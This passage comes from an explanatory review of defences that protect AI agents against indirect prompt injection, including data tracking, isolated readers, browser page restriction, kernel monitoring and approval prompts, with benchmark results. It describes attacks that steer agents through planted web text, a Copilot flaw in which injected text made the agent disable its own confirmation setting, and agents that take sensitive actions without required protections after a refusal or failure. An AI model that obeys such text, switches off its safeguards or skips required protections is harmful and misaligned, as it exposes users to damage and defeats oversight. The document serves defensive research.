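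A false year from a web page has the same label as a correct one, so labels can't protect the answer. They also make research awkward. A researcher often learns from one page where to look next, but in CaMeL the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Kolluri and colleagues build on, is more flexible. Its planner may open untrusted text, but the runtime then treats the planner's context as untrusted and restricts the planner's later tool calls.

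*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to write a branch for everything the program might find there. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Screen content could not add an action to the plan, but it could influence which planned branch the program took.

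Suppose the planner writes a program for the bridge agent that reads pages until three give the same year. No page can change the program or its stop condition, but the year on the attacker's page can still end the loop early or prolong it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing the permitted tools, destinations and arguments for each branch of a plan before the agent reads anything, and having programs outside the model check every request against them. If only untrusted content could show whether a branch's condition is met, the planner asks the user to clarify before it commits to the plan. The checks limit the harm that a wrongly chosen branch can do with tools, but they cannot block a branch in which the agent stops and gives a wrong answer, because that requires no tool.

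### A separate reader for each page

Wen and colleagues designed AGENTSYS to keep the text of web pages out of the main agent's context, where it would otherwise stay for the rest of the run:

1. When the main agent calls a tool, it also lists the fields it wants back, such as a bridge's name and a year. It has to do this before it sees any of the result.
2. The runtime gives the raw result to a worker, a short-lived agent that sees neither the user's request nor the main conversation.
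3. The worker fills in the fields. A program accepts the answer if it is valid JSON, and the main agent never sees the rest of the page.
4. If the worker wants to call another tool that could change something, a model that hasn't seen the page has to approve the call. If that model refuses, another model deletes passages that look like instructions and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

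On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, and the full system cut it to 0.78%. The approval and cleaning steps had a larger effect on task success, which they raised from 56.10% to 64.36%. Cleaning every result without waiting for a refusal cut attack success further, to 0.18%, but task success fell to 50.85%, probably because the cleaning removed facts that the agent needed.

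The program checks that the worker's answer is valid JSON but doesn't check the content of its text fields, so an attacker can still get a sentence into a field meant for a name. When Wen and colleagues automatically refined attacks against their own system, the success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks.

A developer could close most of this gap for the bridge question by accepting only a whole number in a plausible range. A number can't contain an instruction, though it can still be wrong. The restriction would also exclude useful information the developer didn't anticipate, such as a note that two bridges share the name. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent doing exploratory work may not know in advance which fields to ask for.

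### Security, usefulness and cost on the same tasks

Wen and colleagues also ran CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo tasks, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% | 0.82 |
| Progent (rules on calls) | 7.17% | 63.42% | 47.04% | 2.60 |
| CaMeL (data tracking) | 0.00% | 29.97% | 33.39% | 6.09 |
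| AGENTSYS (separate readers) | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% | 3.25 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it more than halved the number of completed tasks and used over seven times as many tokens. AGENTSYS looks best overall, though its own designers ran the comparison with a fixed attack.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That expectation is plausible, since GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and CaMeL needs a correct program before the agent has seen anything. But Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL, the most effective of the ten defences they tested, also reduced task success the most on four of five models. Those five included GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

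Their study is only a partial check on the table above, because it didn't test AGENTSYS and two researchers, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, worked on both papers.

### Web pages in a browser

Rules and labels work best on tools whose names describe what they do. A browser agent mostly clicks, and the same kind of click can post a comment, buy something or reset a password. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, therefore restrict the page itself before the agent sees it:

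1. A model judges whether the task requires each button, link and form field. It sees only the task, the element and the chain of page elements that contain it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence it.
2. A model works down the page and labels each part by who wrote it: the site, its users, its sellers or outsiders such as advertisers. It can label a section headed "Reviews" before reading any review, and no part can receive more trust than the part that contains it.
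3. A program removes third-party content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. It also rejects any click on an element that the agent may not use.

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata with GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of shops, forums and similar sites. Prismata cut the average success rate of three kinds of attack from 85.5% to 0.7%. One kind, meant to make the agent finish early, succeeded 92.5% of the time without Prismata and never with it. This part of the study is one of the few direct tests of a defence against attacks that make agents finish early.

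When not under attack, the agent completed only 29.9% of tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it. Over 20 tasks, Prismata raised the cost of model calls from $1.11 to $1.62, and the time spent on those calls grew about two and a half times. The cost would have been far higher if the system hadn't reused labels from pages it had already processed.

Prismata protects people who visit honest sites where strangers can post. In the bridge example, the page's owner wrote all of it, so Prismata would label the hostile text as the site's own. Villa and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task, so a fake review can still mislead an agent that has to read reviews, just as a false date can mislead one that has to read about bridges.

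### Restrictions in the operating system

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact a server, so a restriction there applies however the agent words its request. The simplest such restriction is a sandbox that confines the agent's commands to one folder and a list of permitted servers.

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built a more flexible version for Linux called Argus:

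1. Argus takes the user's task from the command line or another trusted input and derives a list of files and servers that the agent may use, with the rights it has on each.
2. It watches the agent and every program that the agent starts. Ordinary reads and changes inside the working folder go ahead. Argus holds network transmissions, changes outside the folder and deletions of older files until it has checked them.
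3. If the list doesn't settle the matter, a small language model judges whether the operation fits the task. Argus blocks the operation unless the model approves it with at least 70% confidence.
4. Argus ends only the offending program, so the agent sees a failed command and can continue. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

Argus also tracks sensitive data. If one command reads a password and another tries to send it out, Argus connects the two, even if the destination would otherwise be acceptable.

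Kashyap and colleagues tested four models on 126 attack scenarios with real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked even once:

| Model | Attacks from web pages, without and with Argus | All attacks, without and with Argus | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% and 53.3% | 97.3% and 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% and 60.0% | 55.9% and 27.9% | 4.7% |
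| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% and 0% | 8.1% and 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.7% and 80.0% | 56.8% and 36.9% | 27.9% |

The protection lowered task success by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but it was much weaker against attacks through web pages than against most other attacks. Legitimate web tasks also involve fetching pages and sending requests, so they look much like attacks at the kernel level. With GLM-5.2, Argus missed most of the web attacks and raised a false alarm in every harmless web run.

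The totals for all attacks aren't quite comparable. The paper's detailed results show that most of the totals leave out 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to disable Argus, but the 38.9% for GPT-5.1 includes them. Without those scenarios, GPT-5.1's total would be 44.1%.

Kashyap and colleagues also ran CaMeL with GPT-5.1 on the 126 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 45.2% of them, and task success was 77.0%, compared with 98.2% for Argus. CaMeL did much worse here than on AgentDojo, where it had a perfect score, partly because 15 scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. Another likely reason is that these agents worked through shell commands, and it is harder to write a policy for one general command-running tool than for separate email and payment tools.

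An operating system can restrict only what passes through it. If the email tool runs on another company's server, the kernel can detect a connection to a permitted address but not the email. Kashyap and colleagues say browser agents would need to be monitored at other points.

### Asking a person

When the rules don't establish whether a tool call is safe, the runtime can ask the user. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor makes read-only calls automatically and asks the user before making any others. This gives the user the final decision, but people with prompt fatigue begin to approve requests without considering them.

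Kolluri and colleagues argue that a protection should therefore get credit for the questions it makes unnecessary. If the labels show that a consequential call depends only on trusted data, the runtime can let it proceed. They measure how far an agent gets with a limited number of approvals. For $n$ tasks, let $v_i$ be the number of calls in task $i$ that the policy doesn't allow without approval. Then

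$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking at all. They also add up the requests over all completed tasks. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the results on AgentDojo were:

| When the agent asks | Tasks completed without asking | Requests over all completed tasks |
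|---|---|---|
| Before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Only when a call's labels break the policy | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| The same, with untrusted text hidden from the planner (FIDES) | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| The same, with a planner that knows the policy (Prudentia) | 59.1% | About 17 |

Data tracking thus removed well over half of the requests, and the agent completed more than twice as many tasks by itself. With a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger. Requests fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2 with Prudentia, while the share of tasks completed with unlimited approvals fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%.

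The experiment had no human participants. Instead, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, which tired users fail to do. Their count also leaves out failed tasks. In most of these, the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy, and a real user would have seen those requests too.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to approve a piece of text instead of each tool call based on it. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once and the agent can do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a careless approval covers ten actions. Approving a web page this way would be riskier still, because the page may contain text that the user can't see.

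### Letting a model approve

A second model can answer approval requests in the user's place. Anthropic's Auto Mode for Claude Code does this with an automatic safety check. One researcher designed an attack against Auto Mode that succeeded in most of a small number of attempts.

What such a model reads partly determines how easily an attacker can influence it. The approving model in AGENTSYS receives the user's request and a list of the calls so far, but not the pages. This removes the attacker's most direct route to the model, though a call's arguments can still contain words from a page. Wen and colleagues think occasional mistakes by this model explain the attacks that still succeed. They also warn that it can refuse legitimate calls.

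The approving model in Argus has a harder job, because the record it reads includes file names and commands that may contain an attacker's text. Its instructions are to treat any request for approval in that record as a sign of an attack. This instruction is an advisory limit, with the same weaknesses as other advisory limits. To compensate, Argus blocks an operation if the model returns no answer in time.

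A developer can limit the damage from a wrong approval by applying fixed rules before a model reviews the call. If the rules forbid email to strangers, the runtime blocks the email without consulting the approving model, so an attacker gains nothing by manipulating that model. In Prudentia, the policy determines whether the user has to approve a call, and the model can't skip the approval request.

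### After a refusal

An agent whose tool call is refused may find another way to finish its task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the AutoDojo team) tested seven models on twelve kinds of task, each requiring a protective step before a sensitive action, such as scanning a file before uploading it. The researchers made the service that performs the protective step fail. They planted no text, so the agents were reacting only to an error.

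In 41 of 249 runs with such failures (16.5%), the agent took the sensitive action without the protection. When the failures occurred at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 cases, so a check of the result alone would have missed the lack of protection. Agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no failure.

In a further experiment, agents continued to plan unprotected actions in 68 runs even after they received a genuine message that verification had failed.

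Ma and colleagues then had the runtime check the requirement immediately before the sensitive action, whichever tool the agent used. There were 97 violations without this check and none in 576 runs with it. A properly connected check should prevent every violation, so the more interesting result is how often the agents could still finish their work. When the protective service failed, DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks if the runtime only blocked the action, and all 35 if the refusal also explained how to meet the requirement. With that guidance, GPT-4o mini went from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, though the uncertainty range for that gain reaches zero. The other two models gained less.

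For the bridge agent, a rule against emailing strangers should therefore cover every way of sending a message. If the developer removes the email tool but lets the agent run commands, the agent may still be able to send the same message with a command. A refusal should also include what the agent may do instead, because an agent told only that a call failed may keep trying until it reaches its step limit.

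### What a read-only agent can still get wrong

The developer of the bridge agent can avoid most of this by giving it only search and fetch tools. The attacker's page then can't make the agent send, buy or delete anything, and the user never has to approve a call. The runtime still has to restrict which addresses the agent may fetch.

Even with limits on tool use, a web page can still get the agent to waste time on permitted fetches. It can also give a wrong year, which the agent can repeat without using a tool.

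A separate reader would somewhat reduce the wasted work. If it can pass on only a year, a remark that the research is incomplete never reaches the model that decides whether to stop. The attacker could still prolong the search by supplying a conflicting year.

### Where the settings belong

Enforcing a limit doesn't help if the agent can switch it off. Kashyap and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot that Johann Rehberger reported in 2025. The runtime enforced a confirmation step, but the agent could edit the settings file that controlled it. Planted text could make the agent turn off confirmation in that file and then run a command that the attacker had chosen.

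Argus runs under a separate user account, and the agent can't read or change its settings. In 60 scenarios across the four models, planted text told the agent to shut Argus down, but this never worked. In ten of them, the attack still left the trace that the benchmark counts as success, so protecting the monitor doesn't guarantee that it catches every attack.

A bridge agent with only search and fetch can't edit its settings. If the developer later lets it save notes to disk, the fetch cap, the list of permitted sites and the tool rules should be stored where the agent's account can't write.

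The runtime also has to check the current settings just before each action, because a permission can expire or change after the agent has made its plan. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 cases of this kind. Their system let every outdated action through when it relied on the earlier approval, and rejected them all when it checked again just before acting.
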